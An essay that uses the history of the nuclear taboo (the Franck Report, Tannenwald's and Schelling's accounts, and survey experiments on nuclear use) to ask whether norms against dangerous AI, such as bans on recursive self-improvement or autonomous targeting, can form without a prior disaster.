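# Can norms against dangerous AI form without a catastrophe to remember?

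## The claim that a disaster must come first

The nuclear taboo is the de facto prohibition on using nuclear weapons first. No state has used one in war since August 1945, when the United States destroyed Hiroshima and Nagasaki, and a common explanation is the memory of those two cities. Many people who worry about artificial intelligence (AI) conclude that governments and companies will hold back from its most dangerous uses only after an AI disaster. The scientists who built the atomic bomb argued about whether a catastrophe could teach restraint before anyone had dropped one.

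### The dispute of summer 1945

By June 1945 the war in Europe was over and the Manhattan Project, the secret American programme to build an atomic bomb, was weeks away from its first test. On 1 June the Interim Committee, which advised the Secretary of War on the bomb, recommended using it against Japan as soon as possible and without warning. Some of the project's scientists in Chicago objected. On 11 June seven of them, led by the physicist James Franck, finished a report that dealt more with what would follow the war with Japan than with the war itself.

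Franck, Hughes and colleagues (1945), in *The Franck Report*, expected other countries to have bombs within ten years, and thought that only an international agreement with real controls could head off an arms race. Such an agreement would need trust. A country that had built the weapon in secret and then released it without notice would struggle to persuade anyone that it wanted the weapon abolished. They foresaw a "wave of horror and repulsion" and counted it as a cost, because it would turn other nations against the United States. They proposed instead to show the bomb to representatives of the United Nations in a desert or on a barren island, so that America could tell the world, "You see what weapon we had but did not use." For evidence that the public would accept such restraint they pointed to poison gas, which the United States had stockpiled and left unused, and which Americans told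 pollsters they did not want used even to shorten the war. (Gas was a weapon people remembered, though. Armies had used it from 1915 to 1918.)

Arthur Compton, who ran the Chicago laboratory, attached a covering note that argued against the report. According to the Nuclear Museum's *The Franck Report* (2017), he complained that Franck's group had ignored the lives that using the bomb would probably save, and said that without its use in this war "the world would have no adequate warning" of what the next one would bring. Compton also sat on the panel of four senior physicists who advised the Interim Committee. The panel's *Science Panel's Report to the Interim Committee* (Compton, Lawrence and colleagues, 1945) set out both sides of a split among their colleagues. Those who wanted a demonstration hoped to outlaw the weapon and feared that using it would weaken America's position in later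 negotiations. Others thought that using it would improve international prospects, since they cared more about preventing war than about eliminating one weapon. The panel leaned towards use, and so did the Interim Committee on 21 June, according to the Atomic Archive's *The Manhattan Project*.

Leo Szilard, a physicist who had helped start the project and had served on Franck's committee, tried again in July with a petition to the President. Szilard (1945), in *Petition Request from Szilard to Edward Teller*, asked scientists to go on record against the bombing on moral grounds alone. Edward Teller, later famous for the hydrogen bomb, would not sign. Teller (1945), in *Edward Teller's Reply to Szilard's Request*, saw no chance of outlawing any single weapon, because the more decisive it was, the more surely someone would use it. He thought the only hope was to get the facts before the public,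 which might convince everybody that the next war would be fatal, and "for this purpose actual combat use might even be the best thing."

Szilard's petition gathered well over a hundred signatures at two sites, but neither the President nor the Secretary of War saw it before Hiroshima. Teller eventually changed his mind, and in memoirs written some five decades later he conceded that the scientists should have worked out how to demonstrate the bomb over Tokyo (quoted in Wellerstein, 2012, *Martian perspectives*).

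Franck's group and Teller agreed that the bomb would appal people but disagreed about what people would do in response. In the letter to Szilard, Teller ruled out a taboo on nuclear weapons and hoped that horror would end war itself. Wars continued, and the arms race that Franck's group feared arrived, yet a taboo on this one weapon took hold over the following decades. Neither side had predicted that combination. Nobody ran the demonstration on the island, so the history cannot show whether that would also have led to a taboo.

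### Norm, taboo, law and habit

A norm is a shared standard of right or wrong conduct for a given kind of actor, such as a state, an army or a company. In *Stigmatizing the Bomb*, a study of the origins of the nuclear taboo, Tannenwald (2005) distinguishes the standard from the conduct. The taboo is the belief that using nuclear weapons first is wrong, and that belief may or may not explain why nobody has used them since 1945.

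That separates a norm from mere habit. A state may leave a weapon alone for decades because it has had no occasion to use it, or because it fears retaliation, and its restraint will then last only as long as those circumstances do. Law is different again. It consists of rules that a legislature enacts or that states accept by treaty, and it can exist with hardly any norm behind it, as anyone knows who has watched traffic on an empty motorway. A norm can equally do without a law. When Tannenwald wrote, no treaty explicitly banned the use of nuclear weapons, and the World Court had found in 1996 that their use was "generally" unlawful while declining to settle the case of a state fighting for survival. (A 2017 treaty does ban them, but the nuclear-armed states have stayed out of it.)

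A taboo is an especially strong prohibition on something seen as dangerous, one that people follow without weighing costs and benefits. Tannenwald adds that the nuclear taboo draws a bright line between use and non-use, and that nobody can foresee the consequences of crossing it. The taboo is unusual in that it allows some states to own nuclear weapons and rehearse using them. It also depends partly on people calling it a taboo. Political and military leaders began to do so in the early 1950s, when there was hardly any tradition of non-use.

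### How a norm forms, and how to tell

*International Norm Dynamics and Political Change* (Finnemore and Sikkink, 1998) describes a norm's life cycle in three stages. In the first, emergence, norm entrepreneurs (people or groups who campaign for others to adopt a new norm) try to persuade a first set of states, usually through an organisation such as a charity or a UN body. The battle of Solferino in 1859 transformed Henry Dunant, a Genevan banker, who then helped to found what became the Red Cross. The rule that armies treat medics and the wounded as neutral goes back to that campaign.

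If campaigners win over enough states, the norm reaches a tipping point and a cascade follows, in which other governments adopt it with little pressure at home. They do so because their peers have, because they want to look legitimate, and because leaders like to be well thought of. Finnemore and Sikkink tentatively suggest that tipping rarely happens before a third of all states have accepted the norm. Campaigners for women's suffrage took from 1848 to 1930 to win over 20 states, and some 48 more followed in the next 20 years. About 60 states supported the ban on anti-personnel land mines in May 1997, and 124 did by December.

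A state is critical if the norm cannot achieve its purpose without it. Britain and France both made land mines, so their support for the norm against them counted for more than that of a country with none. For frontier AI, the most capable general-purpose systems at a given time, the critical actors are the United States, China and a handful of companies. A hundred other governments could endorse a norm against building some kind of system without affecting whether anybody builds it.

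The cycle ends in internalization, when people stop discussing the norm. Hardly anyone now debates whether slavery is useful. Many norms never get that far, and many fail before the tipping point.

Finnemore and Sikkink's scheme does not require a disaster. They find two elements in most successful cases, campaigners and their platforms. Favourable events and chance also play a part. Dunant began campaigning after the battle of Solferino, but the suffragists had no comparable disaster to point to. Their success counts against the claim that norms in general need a catastrophe. It counts less against the narrower claim that norms against dangerous technologies need one, because the harm such a norm is meant to prevent may not yet have happened to anybody.

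Since nobody can observe a shared belief directly, the evidence for a norm has to be indirect. Finnemore and Sikkink look for the justifications that actors feel they must give. Tannenwald looks at how people talk, what institutions they build and how their policies change. Their tests boil down to four signs that a norm has formed:

1. The actors it binds state it publicly as a rule for themselves.
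2. They give up something to keep it, as when the American army and marines gave up their nuclear weapons.
3. When someone breaches it, others condemn the breach, or the one responsible offers excuses.
4. People come to take it for granted and no longer argue over whether to comply.

Some of these signs are stronger evidence of a norm than others. A public statement is weak evidence, particularly from a government that never wanted to do what it forswears. Sacrifice is better evidence, though an army may also discard a weapon because it was no use. Excuses are perhaps the strongest, because they come from an actor with every reason to deny that the rule exists. Finnemore and Sikkink's example is the American defence of land mines in South Korea. If there were no norm against mines, the United States would have had nothing to explain. Actors start to take a rule for granted late, if at all,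 and a young norm can be real before they do.

### What a norm on dangerous AI might forbid

"Dangerous AI" is too vague a phrase for a prohibition. At least four acts could be prohibited: building superintelligence (AI that far exceeds the best humans at nearly all intellectual tasks), letting machines choose which people to attack, giving a machine control over the launch of nuclear weapons, and letting AI systems build, test and improve their own successors without human oversight. This last process is usually called recursive self-improvement (Axios, *Anthropic warns AI could soon help build its own successors*, 2026).

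Some people who fear superintelligence would draw the line at self-improvement, because they expect self-improving AI to lead quickly to superintelligence. The Future of Life Institute, a campaign group, warned of a "runaway to superintelligence" in its *Statement* (2026) on self-improving AI. *'Godfather' of artificial intelligence warns an AI 'Chernobyl' is coming* (Kennedy, 2026) reports that Geoffrey Hinton, who won a Nobel Prize for work on neural networks, regards self-improvement as a Rubicon that developers should not cross without sufficient regulation and safety systems, which is a conditional rule and therefore weaker than a taboo.

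Finnemore and Sikkink's survey gives some reason to expect these four norms to fare differently. Norms seem to do better when they are clear and specific, or when they prohibit bodily harm to innocent people, especially if the chain from cause to injury is short. A ban on machines that pick out and kill people fits that description closely, and a rule that a human must order any nuclear launch is at least clear. With superintelligence, the chain is long and disputed, and laboratories have no agreed way to measure whether they have reached the line. Oversight of research comes in degrees, which makes a norm requiring it less clear. So the general claim that no norm on dangerous AI can form could be wrong about weapons and still be right about the systems that Hinton fears most.

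### The argument and its premises

Set out in steps, the case for expecting nothing before a disaster runs like this:

1. The nuclear taboo came from remembering Hiroshima.
2. People judge dangers by the examples they can recall.
3. Policy and norms move only when a disaster supplies such an example.
4. Nothing else can supply it.
5. So no norm on dangerous AI will form before an AI disaster.

Read strictly, the third premise is enough to yield the conclusion. The fourth is meant to rule out the obvious objection that a near miss or a film could provide the vivid example people need. The first two add support, since Hiroshima is the best-known case of the pattern and the psychology of memory offers a reason why it should repeat.

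The first premise has respectable support. The Norwegian Nobel Committee's *Announcement* (2024) of the Peace Prize for Nihon Hidankyo, the Japanese organisation of atomic bomb survivors, describes a worldwide movement that arose in response to the bombings and a norm against using nuclear weapons that "gradually" developed. *Hibakusha group receives Nobel Peace Prize* (Diaz-Maurin and Gaulkin, 2024) reports that the committee also said the survivors' efforts had "contributed greatly" to establishing the taboo. This is a weaker claim than the premise needs. In the committee's account, the bombings prompted years of campaigning that helped establish the taboo, which leaves open how much either would have achieved without the other.

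The argument also claims that a norm cannot form without a disaster. People often confuse this with the claim that a disaster would be enough to produce a norm. A disaster that changed nothing would show that disasters are not sufficient, but they could still be necessary. Refuting necessity takes a single example of a norm against a dangerous technology that formed without a disaster. The distinction also matters to campaigners. If a disaster is necessary, campaigning beforehand can at most make a norm easier to establish afterward, but if it is merely sufficient, campaigners may be able to establish the norm before a disaster happens.

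Compton's covering note of 1945 came close to claiming that combat use was necessary, since the world would otherwise have no adequate warning. Teller claimed only that it might help. Both claims resemble ones made about AI today. In February 2026 Stuart Russell, a computer scientist at Berkeley and a prominent critic of the AI companies, told an audience in New Delhi about a private remark by the chief executive of one of them. NDTV's *"Chernobyl-Scale Disaster" Warning In AI Guru Stuart Russell's Note To World* quotes Russell as saying that the executive thought the scenarios so grim that the best case would be a disaster on the scale of Chernobyl, the Soviet reactor accident of 1986, "because that would get governments to regulate." The remark is second-hand and the executive is unnamed. Taken literally, it means that such a disaster would be enough to bring about regulation. The stronger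 claim, that only such a disaster could jolt world leaders into acting, appears in NDTV's paraphrase of Russell and not in the quotation.

*Big Tech execs playing 'Russian roulette' in the AI arms race* (Bove, 2026) reports Russell's explanation, from the same month, of why the head of an AI company would wait for governments. He says each of the leading chief executives wants to "disarm" but cannot do so "unilaterally", because competitors would overtake the company and investors would remove its head. An executive in that position wants a rule that binds every rival at once. Regulation could provide that without anyone coming to think the forbidden act is wrong, so Russell's remark concerns law at least as much as norms.

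Hinton is more cautious about whether a disaster would be sufficient. *AI Godfather Says to Get Ready for a Chernobyl-Style "Blackout"* (Landymore, 2026) quotes his forecast from early November that "either later this year or next year we'll see Chernobyl", and that this "may be enough to make people really pay attention". He has in mind an AI-powered attack on energy systems that brings down power grids or the world's financial system for a long time. "We could recover from it," he added. The argument depends on recovery, because people can learn restraint from a disaster only if they survive it, and Hinton also sees a significant chance that a superintelligent AI would wipe out humanity. If no norm can form without a disaster, and the first disaster wipes out humanity, the norm will never form.

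## How the nuclear taboo formed after Hiroshima

The nuclear taboo developed slowly after Hiroshima. About 86 percent of Americans surveyed shortly after the war approved of the bombings. As late as 1956 the chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff predicted that the world would accept the use of nuclear weapons as soon as people could get hold of them. Tannenwald finds the first signs of a taboo in the early 1950s and thinks it had largely prevailed by the beginning of the 1960s. If the memory of Hiroshima produced the taboo, the taboo ought to have appeared while the memory was fresh, which makes the fifteen years after the bombing the best test of the argument's first premise.

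### Ordinary weapon or poison

Most American leaders in 1945 saw the atomic bomb as a continuation of the bombing they were already doing. The firebombing of Tokyo in March had killed 80,000 to 100,000 people, compared with perhaps 70,000 to 80,000 who died immediately at Hiroshima. President Truman first justified the attack as repayment for Pearl Harbor and Japanese atrocities. Two months later he offered what became the standard argument, that it had saved American lives. Early protest came only from pacifists, a few church leaders and some of the atomic scientists. An air force study that October treated the bomb as one more weapon within an otherwise unchanged strategy.

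Franck's group had pointed to a different precedent, the restraint on poison gas. Radiation made the comparison awkward for the American government. As reports of radiation deaths arrived from Japan, the War Department and General Leslie Groves, who had run the Manhattan Project, worked to play down the evidence. Tannenwald thinks they feared that people would class the bomb with gas, which President Roosevelt had publicly called inhumane. The 86 percent approval is therefore weaker evidence than it looks. Many of those who approved were probably picturing a very large explosion that ended a war, and knew little about the people who died of radiation weeks later.

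Truman, who knew more, was horrified by the killing. The historian Alex Wellerstein thinks it likely that Truman took Hiroshima for a military base, learned on 8 August that it was a city, and did not know that a second bomb would follow the next day. The day after Nagasaki, Truman ordered the atomic bombing to stop. Wellerstein, in *What You May Not Know About Truman*, calls this Truman's first truly informed major decision about the bomb during the war. Truman told his cabinet that wiping out another 100,000 people was too horrible. According to a cabinet member's diary, which Wellerstein quotes in *Groves to Marshall on third atomic bomb (with reply)*, he disliked the idea of killing "all those kids".

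In 1946 Truman put the bombs in the custody of a new civilian agency, the Atomic Energy Commission, and kept the sole authority to use them. When military leaders pressed for access in July 1948, during the Berlin airlift, he told them that the bomb was not a military weapon and that they had to treat it differently from rifles and cannon. But he also began an immense build-up of nuclear arms, authorised the hydrogen bomb, and handed a small number of weapons to the military during the Korean War. *Eric Ross on Alex Wellerstein’s The Most Awful Responsibility* (Ross, 2026) reports Wellerstein's view that the handover was an unspoken bargain. Truman wanted to dismiss General Douglas MacArthur, the popular commander in Korea, and needed to show the military his support.

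Meanwhile, diplomats were also setting atomic weapons apart from conventional ones. In its first resolution, in January 1946, the UN General Assembly set up a commission to propose ways of eliminating atomic weapons and all others "adaptable to mass destruction". Vannevar Bush, the American science administrator who drafted that phrase, later wrote that he had mainly meant biological weapons. In August 1948 another UN commission formally defined weapons of mass destruction as atomic, radiological, and lethal chemical and biological weapons, together with any future weapon of comparable effect. This definition put atomic bombs of every size in the same class as gas, which Groves had not wanted.

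### Korea and a complaint about a taboo

On 30 November 1950, with UN forces in Korea retreating from the Chinese army, Truman told reporters that he was actively considering using the atomic bomb and that field commanders would decide whether to use it. The statement was untrue, according to *Containing the Atom* (Pauly, 2010), but British Prime Minister Clement Attlee promptly flew to Washington to plead against using the bomb. In November, John Emmerson, a planning adviser at the State Department, had also warned in a memo that if "the next atomic bomb" fell on Asians, revulsion would spread throughout Asia. The Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists (2015), which quotes the memo, gives another reason for restraint, which is that military leaders could not find practical targets.

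Within weeks of Dwight Eisenhower taking office in January 1953, his Secretary of State, John Foster Dulles, was urging the National Security Council to break down what he called the "false distinction" between atomic and other weapons. In October he told the council that "somehow or other we must manage to remove the taboo". This was eight years after Hiroshima, late for a reaction of horror, but before the 1954 hydrogen bomb test that brought large numbers of people onto the streets. So some inhibition had already formed among allies, diplomats and officials before those protests. Dulles had no motive to invent it, since he wanted to be rid of it.

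The Eisenhower administration tried to make the smaller, "tactical" weapons ordinary. A policy document of October 1953 described them as being as available for use as other munitions. In December 1954 NATO officially adopted a policy of using them first if the Soviet Union attacked with conventional forces, and the United States shipped large numbers of them to Europe. In March 1955 Eisenhower told the press that he saw no reason not to use them on strictly military targets, as one would use a bullet. Two years later Dulles wrote in *Foreign Affairs* that nuclear weapons need not cause vast destruction. Tannenwald sees this as an attempt to establish a rival norm, and thinks the administration was responding to a moral objection at home and among allies as much as trying to frighten the Soviet Union.

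The Eisenhower administration's attempt to dispel the nuclear taboo failed, though neither Eisenhower nor Dulles came to share the taboo. As Schelling (2005) remarked in his Nobel lecture, *An Astonishing Sixty Years*, "taboos are not easily dispelled by pronouncing them extinct". By May 1957 Dulles was telling colleagues that if the United States used nuclear weapons in a local war, the world would see it as a ruthless military power, as it had seen Germany. In 1958 Eisenhower estimated that two-thirds of the world and half of American opinion opposed the administration's policy of threatening massive nuclear retaliation.

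### Fallout

By then, people around the world had a new grievance. On 1 March 1954 the United States set off a hydrogen bomb at Bikini, in the Marshall Islands. The explosion was about a thousand times as powerful as the one at Hiroshima and more than twice as powerful as its designers expected. Radioactive dust from the explosion, known as fallout, came down on inhabited islands and on a Japanese fishing boat, the *Lucky Dragon*. All 23 crew members fell ill, and one died that September.

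People had campaigned against the bomb before 1954. In October 1949 citizens of Hiroshima defied the rules of the American occupation to hold the first open rally for abolishing the bomb. The next year 500 million people signed a petition from the communist-led World Peace Council, which was partly an instrument of Soviet policy. The movement that began in 1954 spread much more widely in North America, Western Europe and Japan, and included scientists, churches, students and housewives. Its largest protests were about testing. By July 1953 scientists had found strontium-90, a radioactive substance that can cause cancer, in animal bones and milk products. Albert Schweitzer, the physician and humanitarian, broadcast appeals against the tests in 1957, and some protesters sailed into the test zones.

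Most Americans polled came to support a policy of no first use in the mid-1950s, well before most leaders considered it. In Tannenwald's view, one of the movement's main achievements was to change how people saw the bomb, from an explosive to something more insidious, closer to a chemical or biological weapon. Groves had headed off that comparison in 1945, but it returned a decade later with concern about radioactive fallout in milk.

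This part of the history fits the first premise poorly. Parents in London or New York who joined these protests feared for their own children and feared a war that had not yet happened. Memory probably mattered more in Japan, which already had many thousands of atomic bomb survivors when the *Lucky Dragon*'s crew came home in 1954. Nobody can say how much of the anger there was about the crew and how much was about the bombings of 1945.

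### From opinion into doctrine

Public pressure led the United States, the Soviet Union and Britain to suspend testing in 1958 and to ban tests in the atmosphere in 1963. Governments had never before banned the testing of a weapon. The Cuban missile crisis of 1962 and the growing stalemate between the two arsenals gave both superpowers further reason to put restraint in writing. In the late 1960s the United States accepted its first legal limit on using nuclear weapons when it joined an agreement making Latin America a nuclear-free zone. The Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty of 1972 left each superpower open to the other's retaliation, and in 1978 the nuclear powers gave assurances that they would not use nuclear weapons against non-nuclear members of the Non-Proliferation Treaty. The United States never made a general promise not to use nuclear weapons first, because it had committed to defending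 its allies with them if necessary.

Doctrine changed as well. Robert McNamara, Secretary of Defense from 1961 to 1968, built up conventional forces in Europe to make NATO less dependent on nuclear ones, and he and Secretary of State Dean Rusk let it be known that they would never advise a president to use nuclear weapons first. In September 1964 President Johnson declared that there was no such thing as a conventional nuclear weapon, and that after "19 peril-filled years" any use would be a political decision of the highest order. The Soviet Union officially denied that a war in Europe could stay non-nuclear, but Schelling points out that it spent heavily on aircraft that could deliver conventional bombs, and that these aircraft would have been useless in a war that turned nuclear.

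### Four pathways

Tannenwald sorts these events into four pathways by which the taboo developed. They depend on Hiroshima to very different degrees.

Hiroshima mattered most to the restraint of individual leaders. Truman's revulsion came from casualty reports, and it led him to set rules about custody of the weapons. Pressure from society owed more to fallout and the fear of war, although campaigners could always point to what a bomb had done to a city.

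Power politics could strengthen the taboo even if leaders felt no horror at nuclear weapons. The Soviet Union had large conventional forces and depended less on nuclear weapons than the United States did, so it had an interest in stigmatizing them. Throughout the 1940s and 1950s, it regularly proposed banning them while building its own. American officials correctly called this propaganda, but they could not dismiss it because Western campaigners and many developing countries were making the same demand. Both superpowers also felt they had to attend disarmament talks to keep up appearances, and the talks kept the issue under discussion.

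Repeated non-use is the pathway that depends least on a disaster. Each time a government fights a war without using nuclear weapons, whether from conscience, fear, a shortage of bombs or luck, it adds to a precedent. After enough repetitions, people treat the pattern as an obligation, as Johnson did when he counted the years of non-use. This takes time, and there was a good deal of it because nuclear weapons were hard to make and spread slowly. Anyone hoping for a similar habit of restraint around AI would have to explain why there will be enough time for one to form.

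Tannenwald also allows that chance may have played a part. She writes that if Eisenhower had been president before Truman, the taboo might have developed quite differently or not at all.

### Rival accounts

Schelling, an economist who studied bargaining and conflict, explains the taboo by how obvious its limit is. Adversaries who cannot negotiate can still settle on a limit if it is obvious to all of them, and "no nuclear weapons" is obvious in a way that a cap on their size is not. By the end of Eisenhower's presidency, engineers could make nuclear weapons less powerful than the largest conventional bombs, but the taboo covered these too. Schelling recalls a proposal from the 1970s to generate clean electricity by exploding tiny thermonuclear bombs in underground caverns. Arms controllers and energy analysts rejected it without giving reasons, and as far as he could tell, they felt that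 even good nuclear explosions were bad and should stay that way.

Schelling's explanation does not require anyone to remember Hiroshima. A visible line and a run of years in which nobody crosses it would be enough. Tannenwald replies that people had to draw the line and then defend it. In the negotiations over the Non-Proliferation Treaty, for instance, the Atomic Energy Commission wanted to permit "peaceful" nuclear explosions for industrial purposes, while the American arms control agency wanted the treaty to treat every nuclear explosion alike. Schelling's account also has trouble explaining the early years. He does not recall anyone deciding about Korea in 1950 worrying much about preserving a tradition, so something else must have sustained the non-use of nuclear weapons at first.

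The political scientist T. V. Paul thinks "taboo" is too strong a word. In *The Tradition of Non-Use of Nuclear Weapons*, Paul (2009) describes a tradition that rests on an appreciation of what the weapons do and on the damage that using them would do to the user's reputation. Together these lead nuclear states to deter themselves. In *Taboo or tradition* (2010), he adds that a real taboo forbids people even to discuss breaking it, whereas nuclear states have strategies that call for nuclear use in some circumstances and have considered it in many crises. A tradition can also change under enough pressure. The disagreement is narrower than it sounds, since Tannenwald grants that the nuclear taboo is more fragile than the incest taboo, and Paul accepts that the tradition contains an informal norm. Paul writes that the appreciation of the weapons' effects began with Hiroshima and Nagasaki but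 was "more powerfully entrenched" by the hydrogen bomb tests.

Deterrence is the simplest rival explanation, because a government that expects retaliation needs no norm or memory of Hiroshima to keep it from using nuclear weapons. It explains American and Soviet restraint toward each other well enough from about the end of the 1950s, when each could devastate the other. It does not explain why the United States did not use nuclear weapons in Korea and Vietnam, or the Soviet Union in Afghanistan, against enemies that had none. Nuclear weapons have not always deterred such enemies, either. The Toda Peace Institute's *The myths behind the romantic faith in the bomb* lists the Falkland Islands, which Argentina seized from Britain in 1982, and Russia's Kursk region, which Ukrainian forces entered in 2024. The attackers evidently did not expect a nuclear response.

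Realists, who explain what states do by power and self-interest, have a better objection. Scott Sagan argues that nuclear weapons went unused out of prudence, because leaders weighed material factors and worried about setting a precedent that others might follow. The Korean War partly supports this, since good targets were lacking. Tannenwald answers that the people involved described their reluctance in moral terms. Rusk, for example, wrote that the country would have "worn the mark of Cain for generations." She also notes that the United States, the most powerful state in the world, spent much of the 1950s trying to stop the taboo from forming, and it should have succeeded if norms simply reflected the interests of the strong.

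The case of Richard Nixon and Henry Kissinger seems to fall between the two positions. They could bluff about using a nuclear weapon on North Vietnam, but they knew that other people's beliefs constrained them, whether or not they shared those beliefs. A realist may fairly count this as prudence, but it was prudence about other people's moral views, and they would have had no reason for it if nobody had held such views. The survey experiment in *Atomic Aversion* gives reason to doubt that the public holds them firmly.

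### Whether the taboo needed Hiroshima

The case that the taboo depended on the bombing of Japan rests mainly on Truman. In July 1945 his Secretary of War, Henry Stimson, read him a full account of the bomb test in New Mexico, and he let the plan go ahead. Three weeks later, reports and photographs from Japan made him stop it. Wellerstein regards the feelings Truman began to have then as a major reason the bomb has not been used in war since Nagasaki. Emmerson's memo also supports the case, since he could hardly have warned about the next atomic bomb on an Asian population if there had been no earlier one. Sky History's *What if Hiroshima and Nagasaki never happened* quotes Tannenwald on American leaders' fear of the terrible consequences of nuclear use: "This inhibition would not have existed without a first use on Japan."

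Without 1945, then, the first use might have come in Korea, or later still, from a much larger stockpile. It is less clear that horror would have followed. Schelling asks what would have happened if Truman had used the bomb in Korea. He thinks the revulsion of 1945 might have returned more strongly, or the weapons might have looked effective, especially if commanders had confined them to military targets, but he says nobody knows. Either reaction could also have followed a first use, and an attack on a fleet or an army in open country might have convinced people that Dulles was right.

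Truman's example is less conclusive than it first appears, however. According to Wellerstein, before any atomic bomb fell, Truman backed Stimson in sparing Kyoto because he thought he was choosing a military base over a city. If that is right, Truman objected to dropping an atomic bomb on civilians before Hiroshima but lacked a correct description of the target, which someone could have given him in July. But American bombers had been burning Japanese cities since the spring, and he had not stopped them. The evidence does not show whether he needed to be told what the target was or needed to see the photographs.

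It is much easier to show that Hiroshima was not sufficient. Röhrlich, in *Can nuclear history serve as a laboratory*, calls it too simple to say that the shock of the bombings convinced world leaders that they had to stop the spread of nuclear weapons. Several leading figures of the early nuclear age thought they could not stop it, and more than a decade passed before there was an international nuclear authority. The first serious attempt came in June 1946, ten months after the bombings. Bernard Baruch, a financier whom Truman had appointed as his delegate to the new UN commission, told its members that they had to choose "between the quick and the dead". He proposed an international authority that would own or manage all dangerous atomic activity, with inspections and punishments that no great power could veto. The United States would give up its bombs once the system was working. The Soviet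 Union wanted to ban and destroy the weapons first and set up controls afterwards. In December ten members of the commission voted for the American plan while the Soviet Union and Poland abstained, and the plan went no further.

Hiroshima led Joseph Stalin to speed up his own bomb programme. He knew of the Manhattan Project from his spies and had been running a small programme since 1943. On 20 August 1945, two weeks after the bombing, he put his security chief, Lavrenti Beria, in charge of a crash effort, and the Soviet Union tested its first bomb four years later. Franck's group had feared this arms race, and Kuznick notes that scientists' warnings of it had reached Truman's closest advisers. A catastrophe shows people that a technology is terrible, but it also shows governments that the technology works, and in the late 1940s the second lesson affected policy much more.

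None of this refutes the argument about AI, but it changes what one should expect from a disaster. After 1945, the taboo took at least eight years to become visible to a Secretary of State who opposed it, and about fifteen to prevail.

There is also evidence that the taboo shaped how people remember Hiroshima. American approval of the bombings fell from 86 percent in 1945 to a little over half in 1994. Tannenwald suggests that this was partly because nuclear weapons had lost legitimacy, though declining racism towards the Japanese may be another reason. Forty years of campaigning also contributed to today's memory of the bombing. On the fortieth anniversary, the physicist Alvin Weinberg, who believed that the bomb had saved lives, wrote of the "sanctification of Hiroshima" and compared the commemorations to a religious holiday.

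### The hydrogen bomb

The nuclear taboo covers hydrogen bombs even though no one has ever used one in war, which makes them the closest nuclear example of a stigma without a catastrophe. For Truman, tests were enough to create an aversion to using them. According to History News Network, he was dismayed first by the casualties in Japan and later by the destructiveness of hydrogen bombs in tests, and came to regard both atomic and hydrogen bombs as weapons of last resort.

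The stigma also spread to the neutron bomb, a small nuclear weapon designed to kill by radiation with comparatively little blast. It would have destroyed less than the warheads already in the American arsenal and was arguably easier to square with the traditional ethics of war. When the Carter administration considered building it in 1977 and 1978, opponents argued that a more usable weapon would blur the line between nuclear and conventional war. Carter did not put it into production. Opponents objected to nuclear weapons as a class, largely regardless of how many people this one would kill.

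So people can extend a stigma to a technology that has never caused the catastrophe they fear from it, provided they already group it with one that has. This qualifies the first premise but is not a counterexample to the whole argument. When the hydrogen bomb appeared, people already had a name for such weapons and a measure of what they did, and they described its power in multiples of Hiroshima. Its tests also harmed people on the *Lucky Dragon* and in the Marshall Islands.

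## Whether the taboo depends on remembered horror

The argument's first premise is about how the nuclear taboo began, but people who cite Hiroshima usually also mean that the memory of it still restrains governments. If they are right, we would expect people who know what happened in 1945 to refuse to use a nuclear weapon whatever the military gain, and to refuse more firmly after a vivid reminder.

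Political scientists have tested these predictions with survey experiments, in which they give randomly chosen groups slightly different versions of a fictional news story and compare the groups' answers. The evidence is indirect, because the ideal experiment would include a group that had never heard of Hiroshima, and such a group is hard to recruit.

### What people will trade

In *Atomic Aversion*, Daryl Press, Scott Sagan and Benjamin Valentino asked Americans about a strike on an Al Qaeda site and varied how much more effective a nuclear weapon would be than a conventional one. Respondents' willingness to use nuclear weapons rose steeply with the military advantage, though the odds of success should hardly have mattered if they had felt a taboo. Those who still objected were mostly afraid of setting a precedent that might lead another state to use nuclear weapons against America or its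 allies.

Janina Dill later joined Sagan and Valentino to run a similar test in the United States, Britain, France and Israel. *Public Opinion Between Rearmament and Crisis of the Nuclear Taboo* (Battistelli and Farruggia, 2025) describes the scenario, in which terrorists in Libya were preparing a chemical attack on the respondent's capital city. A conventional strike had a 45 percent chance of destroying their laboratory and a nuclear strike had a 90 percent chance, with 2,700 casualties either way. French respondents were as willing as Americans to use nuclear weapons, and Israelis were at least as willing.

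In *Revisiting Hiroshima in Iran*, Sagan and Valentino (2017) modeled a scenario on Truman's choice in 1945. Iran has started a war that has already killed more than 10,000 American soldiers, and the president can either invade, losing another 20,000 American lives, or destroy an Iranian city to end the war. They presented this choice to a representative sample of Americans in 2015. *Does the Noncombatant Immunity Norm Have Stopping Power?*, also by Sagan and Valentino, reports that 56 percent preferred a nuclear strike that would kill 100,000 civilians to the invasion. In a separate group told that conventional bombs would kill the same number, 67 percent preferred the air strike. Using a nuclear weapon instead of conventional bombs therefore lowered support by about 11 percentage points.

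Most respondents preferred the invasion to a nuclear strike that would kill 2 million. But 60 percent said they would approve if the president ordered that strike. Sagan told Stanford News (2017) that this was the study's most shocking finding. Another version added the option of a peace deal that left Iran's supreme leader as a spiritual figurehead without political power. In that version, 41.1 percent took the deal and 40.3 percent still wanted the nuclear strike (Preble, *How Americans Feel About Going to (Nuclear) War*, 2017).

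These Americans knew about Hiroshima, and public support for the bombing had fallen since the war. Preble reports that in November 1945, 53.5 percent backed the use of both bombs, and another 22.7 percent wished Truman had dropped many more before Japan could surrender. By 2015 those figures were 28.5 and 2.9 percent, and the most popular answer was a demonstration over an unpopulated area, roughly what Franck's group had proposed. Yet a majority chose the bomb when Sagan and Valentino posed the same choice in a hypothetical war with Iran.

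A likely reason is that Americans remember both the burned city of Hiroshima and the claim that the bomb ended the war and saved the soldiers who would have had to invade. The Iran story reproduces that claim almost exactly. So the result is strong evidence against the idea that knowing about Hiroshima makes people refuse, but weaker evidence about people who have the victims in mind.

### Telling people what a bomb does

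In a 2018 YouGov survey, Lisa Langdon Koch and Matthew Wells asked Americans to choose between nuclear and conventional weapons for a strike on a country that was trying to build nuclear weapons. Some respondents read nothing about the effects of either weapon, some read about the damage to buildings and the environment, and some read about what would happen to civilians. *Do Americans Support Using Nuclear Weapons Because They Don’t Understand the Consequences?* (Koch and Wells 2019) reports that 22 percent of those who read nothing chose the nuclear strike, compared with 14 percent of those who read about the civilians. The difference in approval was much larger. If the president chose a nuclear strike, 67 percent of those who read nothing would approve, compared with 35 percent of those who read about the harm to civilians.

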